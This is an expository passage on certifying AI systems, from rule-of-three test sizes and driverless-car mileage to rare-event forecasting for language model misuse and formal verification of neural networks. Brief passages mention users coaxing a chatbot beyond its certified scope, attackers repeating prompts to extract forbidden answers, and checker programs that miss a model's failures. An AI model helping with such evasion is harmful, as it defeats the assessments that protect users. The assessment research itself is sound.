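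Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer customers' questions about card fees. A wrong answer may cost a customer money, so the metric can be the share of answers that state a fee incorrectly. The assessor can test the model on a random sample of real customer questions, compare it with the bank's telephone staff, and report separate results for customers who write in poor German. The bank can set a threshold based on what a wrong answer costs. None of this requires a theory of the model's general ability, and a high score on a coding benchmark would be irrelevant.

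The restriction has to hold in practice, however, which is difficult with chatbots. Unlike a pedestrian detector, which receives whatever appears on the street, a chatbot takes its input from a user who can rephrase a question until the answer changes. Nessler and colleagues acknowledge that random samples of ordinary questions do not predict what a determined user can extract. If a customer coaxes the bank's assistant into recommending shares, the certificate for card fees does not cover that advice, so the bank needs another way to keep the conversation on fees.

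## Working out how much testing a claim needs

The bank with the card-fee assistant has a metric, a threshold and a way to draw real customer questions at random. Its assessor must now decide how many questions to ask, which depends mostly on how rare the failure has to be. The number of tests is manageable for wrong card fees, but showing that fatal crashes are rare enough takes more testing than any maker can do before launch.

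### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose the assistant gives a wrong answer to a randomly drawn question with probability p. It then answers one question correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent questions in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants a clean run to be very unlikely for an assistant that only just breaks the limit in the certificate. The usual meaning of "very unlikely" is 5%, so the test needs

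(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the bank's limit is one wrong answer in 1,000, the exact formula gives 2,995 questions and the rule of three gives 3,000.

An assessor who sees no errors in 3,000 answers can claim, with 95% confidence, that the assistant's failure rate is below one in 1,000. An assistant with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or higher would get through 3,000 answers without an error at most 5% of the time. The chance that this particular assistant is good enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how many bad assistants makers submit.

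Good systems can also fail under this rule. An assistant ten times better than the limit would still make at least one mistake in 3,000 answers about 26% of the time. An assessor can allow a few failures, but only in a longer test. The pedestrian detector's test, with 10,000 encounters and a 99.9% requirement, is long enough. A detector exactly at the limit would miss ten pedestrians on average and would miss four or fewer only about 3% of the time, so the assessor can pass a detector with up to four misses. If the authority requires 99.99% instead, the rule requires about 30,000 encounters without a miss, so even a perfect score on 10,000 is not enough.

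### Deaths per mile and failures per flight

The best-known use of the formula is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. It starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

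That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, an assessor would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars, and safer cars would take longer. Injuries are far easier to test for. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come close to RAND's figure for a perfect record on deaths, but the company reached them only by carrying paying passengers, which a certificate would have had to permit in advance.

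Aircraft software has stricter targets. In a 1993 NASA study, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. This is an average of one failure per ten billion hours. The expected wait for a failure would be 1.14 million years when testing one copy of the software, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the target would take about three times as long, with no failures in that time.

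Less critical functions have looser targets. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) lists approximate failure rates for the grades in several safety standards, and the rule of three converts these rates into test times. The strictest grade is A in aviation and D for cars.

| Grade | Failures per hour | Clean hours needed | Time with 1,000 copies on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, level A | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342 years |
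| Cars, level D | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34 years |
| Cars, level A | 1 in a million | 3 million | 4 months |
| Aviation, level C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 13 days |
| Aviation, level D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 hours |

Statistical testing is therefore practical for the lower grades and for equipment that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown system. IEC 61508's strictest target for such equipment is roughly one failure in 10,000 uses, and 30,000 trials without a failure would support a claim to meet it.

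Western aviation regulators avoid the problem at the top of the table. They require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that, for design faults, they accept evidence of good development practice under DO-178C instead of a statistical demonstration. Such evidence helps little with a neural network, because tracing code to requirements and measuring coverage reveal so little about it. Its certifier therefore has to rely much more on the kind of statistical testing that proved impossible in aviation.

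Engineers can also try to build a reliable system from less reliable parts. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, each of which misses one person in 10,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same person only once in 100 million encounters, and the assessor can support that claim if each detector completes 30,000 trials without a miss. But fog can make both detectors miss the same person. Butler and Finelli object that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. To check the assumption, a tester would have to count joint failures, which would take the long testing that the second detector was meant to avoid.

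### Why fixing bugs does not shorten the test

Developers repair the faults that testing exposes, so the failure rate falls as testing goes on. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the rate after each repair and extends it to predict the latest version's rate. If the curve falls steeply, the predicted rate might seem to reach one in a billion long before a test could confirm it.

Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from an experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, and on average each repair cut it to about a quarter of its previous value. To meet the one-in-a-billion target for a 10-hour flight, flight software that processes ten inputs a second can fail on at most about three inputs in a million billion. On the fitted curve, the program reaches that rate after 23 repairs.

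However, the developers must find the 23rd bug before they can repair it. By then the program fails about once in 100 trillion inputs, so at ten inputs a second they would wait 340,000 years on average for that bug to cause a failure. The wait for the other five programs ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The model saves some time because nobody has to test the final version from scratch, but far too little to matter.

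Retraining makes the method even less suitable for a neural network, because it changes far more than one fault. Bishop and colleagues point out that attempts to remove defects from a learned system might only make its failure rate go up and down. For driverless cars, a popular trend to track is the number of times per mile that a human safety driver takes over. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, consider this trend useful for planning tests but wrong as a measure of safety. As the car improves, its safety driver may trust it more and pay less attention, so fewer takeovers can also mean that drivers are missing moments when they should step in.

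### A billion uses a day

A language model can answer test questions much faster than a car can drive test miles, but people also use it far more often. To show that a model misbehaves in fewer than one answer in a million, an assessor needs to check about 3 million answers and find no failures. If the public uses the model a billion times a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures a day. To show that there is less than one failure a day, the assessor would have to check about 3 billion answers, equal to three days of the model's entire traffic, and find no failures.

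Actual tests are much smaller. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, say that evaluations usually use hundreds to thousands of queries. Running 1,000 queries without a failure supports a claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%. At a billion uses a day, that would allow up to 3 million failures daily.

Small tests are also poor at separating good models from excellent ones. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues contrast models that are 99.9% accurate with models that are 99.999% accurate, which fail a hundred times less often. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a 99.9% model has a 37% chance of a perfect score, which would make it look the same as a 99.999% model that also got every question right.

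### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Even when a model gives a harmless answer, an assessor can estimate how likely it was to give a dangerous one. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question may get 9,999 refusals and one dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They estimate this probability for every query in a test and use the highest values to predict how high it would go in a much larger set of queries.

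They first convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q), which spreads out the tiny values. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line. Extending it gives the likely score of the worst query in a larger set. An invented example shows how fast the risk can grow:

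| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

If an assessor asked the first 1,000 queries once each, all the answers would almost certainly be harmless. Yet the pattern across those queries already suggests that 100,000 queries will include one that draws a harmful answer about one time in ten.

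The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a range of test sizes, their forecasts for the single worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst.

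*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that the method usually overestimates risk, which is the safer error. The method can underestimate risk when the test set happens to contain no example of a rare type of query on which the model often fails. The forecasts can show a developer where to look for trouble, but they are less useful for deciding whether a model meets a threshold. With a tenfold error, the true failure rate could be one in 300,000 when the forecast is one in 3 million.

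Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also from 2026, creates unsafe versions of the model under test and collects harmful answers from them. If an unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. The results matched those of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers from the original model with no harmful ones among them would only support an upper limit of 0.6% on the rate of harmful answers.

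The correction works only if the unsafe version fails in all the ways the original does. If it rarely fails in one of those ways, the few samples of that failure get enormous weights, and the estimate becomes unstable or collapses, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). An objection posted with *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which extrapolates from a mixture of a normal and an unsafe model, illustrates the problem. Adding more of the unsafe model might make "numbskull" a more common insult without affecting "buffoon", and an estimate from that trend would then leave out every "buffoon".

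Researchers published several alternatives in the second half of 2026. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no unsafe model. It pauses the original model partway through its answers and uses more of its samples on the beginnings that look most likely to end in a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It reports that one existing method often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero, a dangerous error for a certifier to rely on. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of producing realistic examples of rare behaviour, and none of the earlier training methods beat collecting real examples by brute force and training a model on them.

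These methods can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. But unlike the rule of three, which holds for any type of failure, the forecasts are reliable only if the test came close to every important type of failure, which a certifier has no way to confirm.

### What the formula takes for granted

The rule of three holds only if each trial is independent of the others, the test contains the same mix of inputs as real use, and the assessor recognises every failure.

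The 10,000 encounters in the pedestrian detector's test might come from only 500 drives. If the weather and the state of the camera determine the outcome for a whole drive, the assessor has 500 independent trials, and a perfect score supports a miss rate below 0.6% instead of 0.03%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how a cautious assessor's confidence should change if the trials may not be independent. Confidence rises with each clean result at first, but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean run could also mean that the car has driven only in easy conditions. Sampling from many drives, places and seasons therefore gives better evidence than a longer recording of the same street.

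Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was tested on and the inputs it receives in use. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in normal daylight and one in 100 when the sun is low. If low sun makes up 1% of the test, the overall miss rate is 0.02% and the detector easily meets its 99.9% requirement. In a northern winter, low sun might make up 20% of the driving, and the same detector would miss 0.21% of pedestrians, about twice the limit.

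Ordinary machine-learning tests are bad at revealing this. As Lohn explains, developers usually test on examples held back at random from the training collection, so the test data resembles the training data more closely than data from the street does. Lohn also finds that accuracy falls gradually as inputs become less familiar, so a certifier who wants to limit the operating conditions has no obvious cutoff. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs helps if a person can take over, but a driverless car has nobody to do so.

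It can be hard to tell whether a test result counts as a failure. If a safety monitor makes the car brake and no collision follows, the assessor doesn't know whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts reconstruct what would have happened without braking, using a simulation that may itself be wrong. A language model test might produce 3 million answers, too many for people to read, so another program has to check them. If that program wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, people must review 300 false alarms. If it makes the same mistakes as the model under test, it misses those failures however many answers it checks. Jones and colleagues often used a proxy instead, such as the probability that the model would name a key ingredient.

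Random samples of ordinary questions do not cover users who are trying to cause a failure, and anyone can copy a successful prompt once it is online. By the rule of three, if a query has a 1% chance of getting a forbidden answer, an attacker who repeats it about 300 times has a 95% chance of success. Jones and colleagues limit their forecasts to attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers. A certifier can still report that a skilled team spent 200 hours on attacks without success, which is evidence of how much effort an attack takes but does not give a failure rate.

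### Adding what is known about the design

The rule of three doesn't use anything the assessor knew before the test. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then updates it with the test results. But nobody can justify a complete prior for a new car, and when a test produces no failures, arbitrary details of the prior can determine the conclusion.

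Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for the probability θ that the car meets its engineering goal, a failure rate of ε, and for the lowest failure rate that is physically plausible. They then consider every prior that fits these statements and use the one that gives the least confidence. After a clean test, the worst case is a car that has a rate of exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise a rate just above p, the limit in the claim. Bayes' rule then gives

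confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting the confidence to 95% and solving for the number of miles gives, very nearly,

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Suppose the maker aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers but claims only that it is at least as safe as they are. If the assessor is 90% sure in advance that the car meets the goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough to support the claim, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the car needs 476 million. The requirement matches RAND's figure when the assessor is about 50% sure.

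The saving is smaller than it seems, because an assessor who is 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than people is already at least 90% sure that it is as safe as people. The 69 million miles only raise that figure to 95%. Most of the confidence has to come from other sources, and Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, the record of similar products, and simple backup systems that avoid machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Such prior beliefs have sometimes been badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

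The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the engineering goal, however many miles the cars drive without a death. Once deaths occur, it requires far more miles. After 43 deaths, it takes 79 billion miles to show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers, compared with about 5 billion for RAND's method.

Zhao and colleagues also use it for one form of distribution shift, a move to another city. Suppose the car has completed its 69 million miles in the first city. If the assessor is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs another 19 million clean miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, more than the first city required. This is because the assessor's 90% confidence in the design was about the first city, and it applies to the second only through the weaker belief that the second is no more dangerous.

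### When the log does not record the type of failure

Conservative inference can still produce false confidence if the data lack detail. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either lets a driverless car carry out its planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre, but a crude log may record only that it failed, not how. Their assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions, and needs to be 95% confident of the claimed limit.

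The missing detail makes no difference until there is a failure. If the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake, an assessor who knows the type of mistake needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor with the crude log would calculate that about a thousandth as many are enough. Without some minimum rate for each type of failure, the better-informed assessor could never regain that confidence, however long the monitor ran without another mistake.

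This is because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two types of mistake. If the assessor can't rule this out, the mistake that just happened might be one that only a bad monitor makes, and a single case would then be strong evidence against the monitor. An analysis that combines the two types leaves out this possibility, so the assessor with less information ends up more confident.

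Both results are worst cases, and the targets are illustrative. The thousandfold gap also depends on assuming that each type of failure has a probability of at least one in a million billion, a probability too small to measure. The practical advice does not depend on the exact size of the gap. Makers should log the type of every failure. If the types are unknown, the assessor should repeat the calculation for each possible combination and use the lowest resulting confidence.

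### Growing the fleet in steps

All of these claims are about long-term failure rates. An authority deciding whether a fleet may operate next year can ask the easier question of how likely the fleet is to get through that year without causing an accident. Bishop and colleagues show how to answer it using evidence from past operation, so that each safe period justifies the next, larger one.

The simplest calculation starts with the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults. If it does have one, the worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. If the prior probability of no faults is 92%, safe operation so far gives 95% confidence that about five times as much further operation will also be safe. One safe year for a fixed fleet of driverless trucks in a mine could therefore justify about five more years of operation.

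A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. The allowance brings the total to six times the past amount, which takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long to reach. One safe year therefore covers only about another year and a half. In one example, five vehicles operate for two years and the factory then starts adding ten a month, which cuts the period covered to 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below 15.4 months.

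The authors consider a high probability of zero faults plausible for simple safety monitors in mines and factories, but not for cars on public roads. For cars, they offer an approximation that is valid only for early trials. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and the authority accepts a 10% chance of an accident during the trial. If one test car drives safely for a month, the trial can expand to three cars the next month and, if those are also accident-free, to nine the month after. A single accident removes all the confidence. This is reasonable in a small trial but makes the method unusable for a large fleet, where even acceptably safe cars will eventually have an accident.

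Under the same fivefold allowance, a language model that had completed 10 million uses without a failure would be allowed 50 million more, and three such steps would take the total past 2 billion. But the assessor would have to be 92% sure that the model cannot produce the failure at all, which is hard to believe of a system that may give a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts at the same question. The first users must also resemble later ones, which trusted testers do not. The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but makers of driverless cars and language models update them often. After each update, the count of failure-free operation restarts from zero unless the assessor has good reason to think the new version is at least as safe.

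## Looking inside: what can be proved about a neural network

A test covers only the inputs an assessor tries. With formal verification, an assessor who has a network's parameters can sometimes prove mathematically that the network has a property for every input in a stated set. The assessor then doesn't need a random sample or a long record of safe operation to support the claim. But formal verification works only for properties that can be written as a formula, and even then the computation may take too long.

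### Too large to read or too costly to check

People who call neural networks too complex to certify may mean that a network is too large for a person to follow, or that checking a property would take too much computation. A network can have either problem without the other. VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is far too large for a person to read, but a program proved all 18 properties it was given about the network, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The same competition included networks with as few as 100 parameters that encode logic puzzles. Their builder knows what every unit does, but the time needed to check such a network can grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle.

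Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to check a network, but they don't help an assessor understand why it gives a particular answer. Interpretability research addresses that question.

### A proof for a network with two units

Most of the networks in this section use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. A very small network of this kind is

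y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

Suppose the certificate requires that y never exceeds 1. Testing x = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 gives y = 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. All five outputs meet the requirement, but infinitely many values of x remain untested.

The simplest way to cover them all is interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of each unit's output. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The second unit receives a number between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore between −1 and 2. That range is correct but too wide to prove the requirement. The difference could equal 2 only if x were 2 for the first unit and at most 1 for the second, and interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same x.

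Splitting the problem removes this slack. The first unit simply passes x on, because x is never negative. The sign of the second unit's input is undecided, so the verifier takes each sign in turn:

- If x is at most 1, the second unit gives 0 and y = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is at least 1, the second unit gives x − 1 and y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

These cases cover every x from 0 to 2, so y never exceeds 1.

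The best tools avoid splitting where they can. They use the fact that ReLU(z) ≥ az for any slope a between 0 and 1. Putting x − 1 in place of z gives y ≤ x − a(x − 1). This bound allows y to reach 2 when a = 0 and 1.5 when a = ½. When a = 1, it gives y ≤ 1 for every x, which proves the requirement in one step. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, searches for good slopes automatically and splits only where its bounds are still too loose.

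### Why the cost can explode

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so a network with k undecided units may require checking up to 2ᵏ cases. That is about a billion cases for 30 undecided units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies these case splits as the main obstacle, because the rest of such a network is linear arithmetic, which standard methods handle easily.

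*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that postpones the splits. It temporarily allows the input and output of a ReLU to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a unit only if the repairs fail. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the method to image networks, many of the splits are unnecessary.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. In problems of this kind, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network so that any input that violates the property solves the puzzle. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

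For a certifier, this means that no known tool is guaranteed to finish in reasonable time on every network a maker might submit. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to check. Four tools solved all 100 of the competition's puzzle networks, which use the same kind of construction with up to 100 variables. Those networks were meant to test whether verifiers give correct answers.

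It is also easier for an outsider to check that a property fails than that it holds. The verifier can demonstrate a failure by producing an input that violates the property, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. A proof that the property holds may have an enormous number of cases to check.

### From days to seconds

Katz and colleagues demonstrated their method on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks with 300 units each. Each network receives five numbers that describe an encounter, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One of the ten properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

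The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property with a limit of 116 seconds each. The property held in 139 and failed in 47. Each failure comes with an example encounter, so an engineer can decide whether the network or the requirement is wrong.

ACAS Xu suits verification unusually well, because it has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. The competition's other networks show how results change when those conditions don't hold:

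| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled by the winning tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 each | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of encounters | 186 of 186 (139 hold, 47 fail) |
| Filter for chatbot questions | 4,000 | Rewording a question does not change its class | 1,080 of 1,080 (418 hold, 662 fail) |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny brightness changes do not alter the label | 123 of 200 (all hold) |
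| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Brightness changes do not alter the label | 36 of 45 (all fail) |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Pixel changes do not alter the label | 18 of 18 (all hold) |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends less on its number of parameters than on how many units' signs remain undecided. If only a few pixels of a photograph can change slightly, most of VGG16's units keep the same sign, so the verifier has few units to split. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder because they also multiply and normalise their internal values. The transformer test used deliberately shallow and narrow networks, and the winning tool still left 77 of 200 properties undecided.

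The traffic-sign results are a reason not to rely on accuracy scores alone. One of the three networks classifies 96% of German signs correctly, but the competition's tools could not prove a single label stable in any of the three, and they found violations in most cases.

Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. When the network had to tolerate changes of 2 brightness steps out of 255, it labelled 84% of test images correctly, and a verifier could prove 66% both correct and stable. For changes of 8 steps, these figures fell to 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks label well over 90% correctly. Even with such training, 2,994 of Kaulen's 60,000 checks on six networks ran for the full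 1,000 seconds without an answer, and these took about 35 days of computing altogether. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for language models. Limiting how sharply a transformer's output can respond to its input weakens the model considerably and yields only very small guarantees.

### Whether to trust the verifier

Verifiers are programs and have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94.

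For a certifier, the most dangerous error is a false report that a property holds. The competition can expose such an error only if the correct answer is known in advance or another tool finds a counterexample. On the small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, although it came tenth overall and the winner could prove only 123. ACT may have been right each time, but the test's designers warn that the test may fail to reveal unsound verifiers, because they had already removed images for which they could find a counterexample.

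A better safeguard is for the verifier to write out its proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, was written largely by an AI coding assistant over two months and had no recorded wrong answers. If such tools produced checkable proofs, an assessor would not have to decide whether to trust their code.

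Many verification methods treat numbers as exact, but computer chips round them, and different chips or software may round differently. A property that holds by a tiny margin in exact arithmetic could therefore fail in the car. The certificate should require a margin larger than the possible rounding error.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for networks that are too large to verify directly. The system runs the network on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to that label, not to the network's answer on the original image.

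Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where every colour value runs from 0 to 1, and let pA be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label. No change to the image smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

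The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the images that get the winning label from all others. For a given pA, no other shape of boundary lets a shorter move overturn the vote. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the winning side, the flat boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the original image. Moving the image straight towards the boundary reduces the winning share, which reaches 50% at the boundary.

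The assessor has to estimate pA by sampling, so the guarantee is partly statistical. By the rule of three, if about 300 noisy copies all get the same label, the assessor can be 95% confident that pA is at least 0.99. Doubling the radius to 2.33 at the same noise level would require a pA of about 0.9999984, and therefore about 1.8 million copies that all get the same label. More noise also increases the radius, but it hides details that the network needs to recognise anything.

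Smoothing needs no access to the parameters and works for a network of any size, but the computation it requires is a serious problem for a car. At 30 frames a second, 300 copies of each frame mean 9,000 runs of the network every second.

### Why a small change in pixels is a narrow notion of safety

A radius of 1.16 is too small to cover turning a single black pixel white, which is a change of √3, or 1.73, because three colour values each move from 0 to 1. The protection this radius gives also varies greatly with the size of the image. If every value changes equally, it allows about five brightness steps per value in the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values, but only about an eighth of a step in a high-definition image with 6.2 million values.

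Stability is also different from correctness. If the pedestrian detector misses a man carrying a mattress, a verifier may be able to prove that it would still miss him after any small change to the photograph. Each proof also covers only one photograph and small changes to it, so even ten thousand proofs would leave almost all possible street scenes uncovered.

Researchers concentrate on small pixel changes largely because they can state the property to be proved without defining a pedestrian. They take a photograph that a person has already labelled and require the network to give the same label to every image that differs only slightly from it. Such proofs protect against some deliberate tampering and slight sensor noise, but they don't cover pedestrians hidden by vans, which is a more common problem than sensor noise.

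Some of the competition's tests replace pixel changes with more meaningful ones. MetaRoom covers small movements of a camera indoors, and the best tools proved 93 of its 100 properties. However, the movements are tiny. For example, the camera moves a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a microsecond.

Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network. In a test based on a controller for taxiing aircraft, the generator takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other variation in the scene, and draws the matching camera view. The verifier then handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and nine tools settled all 60 properties. Such a proof covers every picture the generator can draw within the stated ranges. If the generator never draws snow on the taxiway, the proof does not cover snow.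 Nobody has a formula for how closely the generator's pictures must resemble those from the real camera.

### How aviation plans to use such evidence

The aviation industry has strong reasons to want proofs, because neither testing nor the usual development evidence can show that a neural network meets the industry's strictest targets. The standards body SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. The committee's first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), sets out what a new standard would need in order to allow machine learning in safety-critical airborne and ground systems.

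That standard, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, will give guidelines for developing and assuring aeronautical equipment that uses machine learning. The draft was open for comment until mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for a meeting at the US Federal Aviation Administration, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. It is unclear whether the committee met that date. EUROCAE has also planned supporting documents for June 2027, including one on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

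The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) organises its guidance around "learning assurance". The applicant must show that it has found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the trained network handles new inputs and remains stable when inputs vary. Formal verification is one possible source of evidence for stability, and EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on this use in April 2023.

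Collins also contributed a realistic example to the verification competition. Its three networks estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part, such as a bearing or a pump, from recent sensor readings. Engineers can state several useful requirements for such a network:

- If up to 16 readings are off by a given percentage, the estimate may change only within set limits.
- If a reading shifts in a given direction, the estimate must move the right way.
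- If the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

Seven tools settled all 62 properties, of which 45 held and 17 failed. Collins describes this kind of assessment as crucial for showing that a network has no unintended functions. A proof can partly replace the tracing used for ordinary software, since it rules out unwanted behaviour throughout a stated region. But the first two kinds of requirement apply only around particular readings from a test set, so the assessor still has to judge whether those readings represent real flights.

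### Language models and the specification gap

The obstacle to exhaustive proof is simpler for language models, which have too many possible inputs to check. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the words and word fragments it reads and writes, so there are about 4 × 10³⁷ possible inputs of just eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all, and that practical verification therefore needs inputs with a structure the verifier can exploit.

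*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes the opposite approach and tests whether GPT-2's next token stays the same when the numbers that represent an individual input change by up to 0.002. The method certified 54% of cases when the researchers multiplied its error estimate by 1.5 for safety. Some certificates were wrong, so they raised the multiplier to 2, which removed every error they could find but cut the share to 40%. This multiplier is an empirical safety factor, not a proof. By the rule of three, finding no errors in the study's 150 separate samples still allows an error rate of up to 2%. Changes this small also probably don't turn the input into any other actual word, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when a user rephrases a question.

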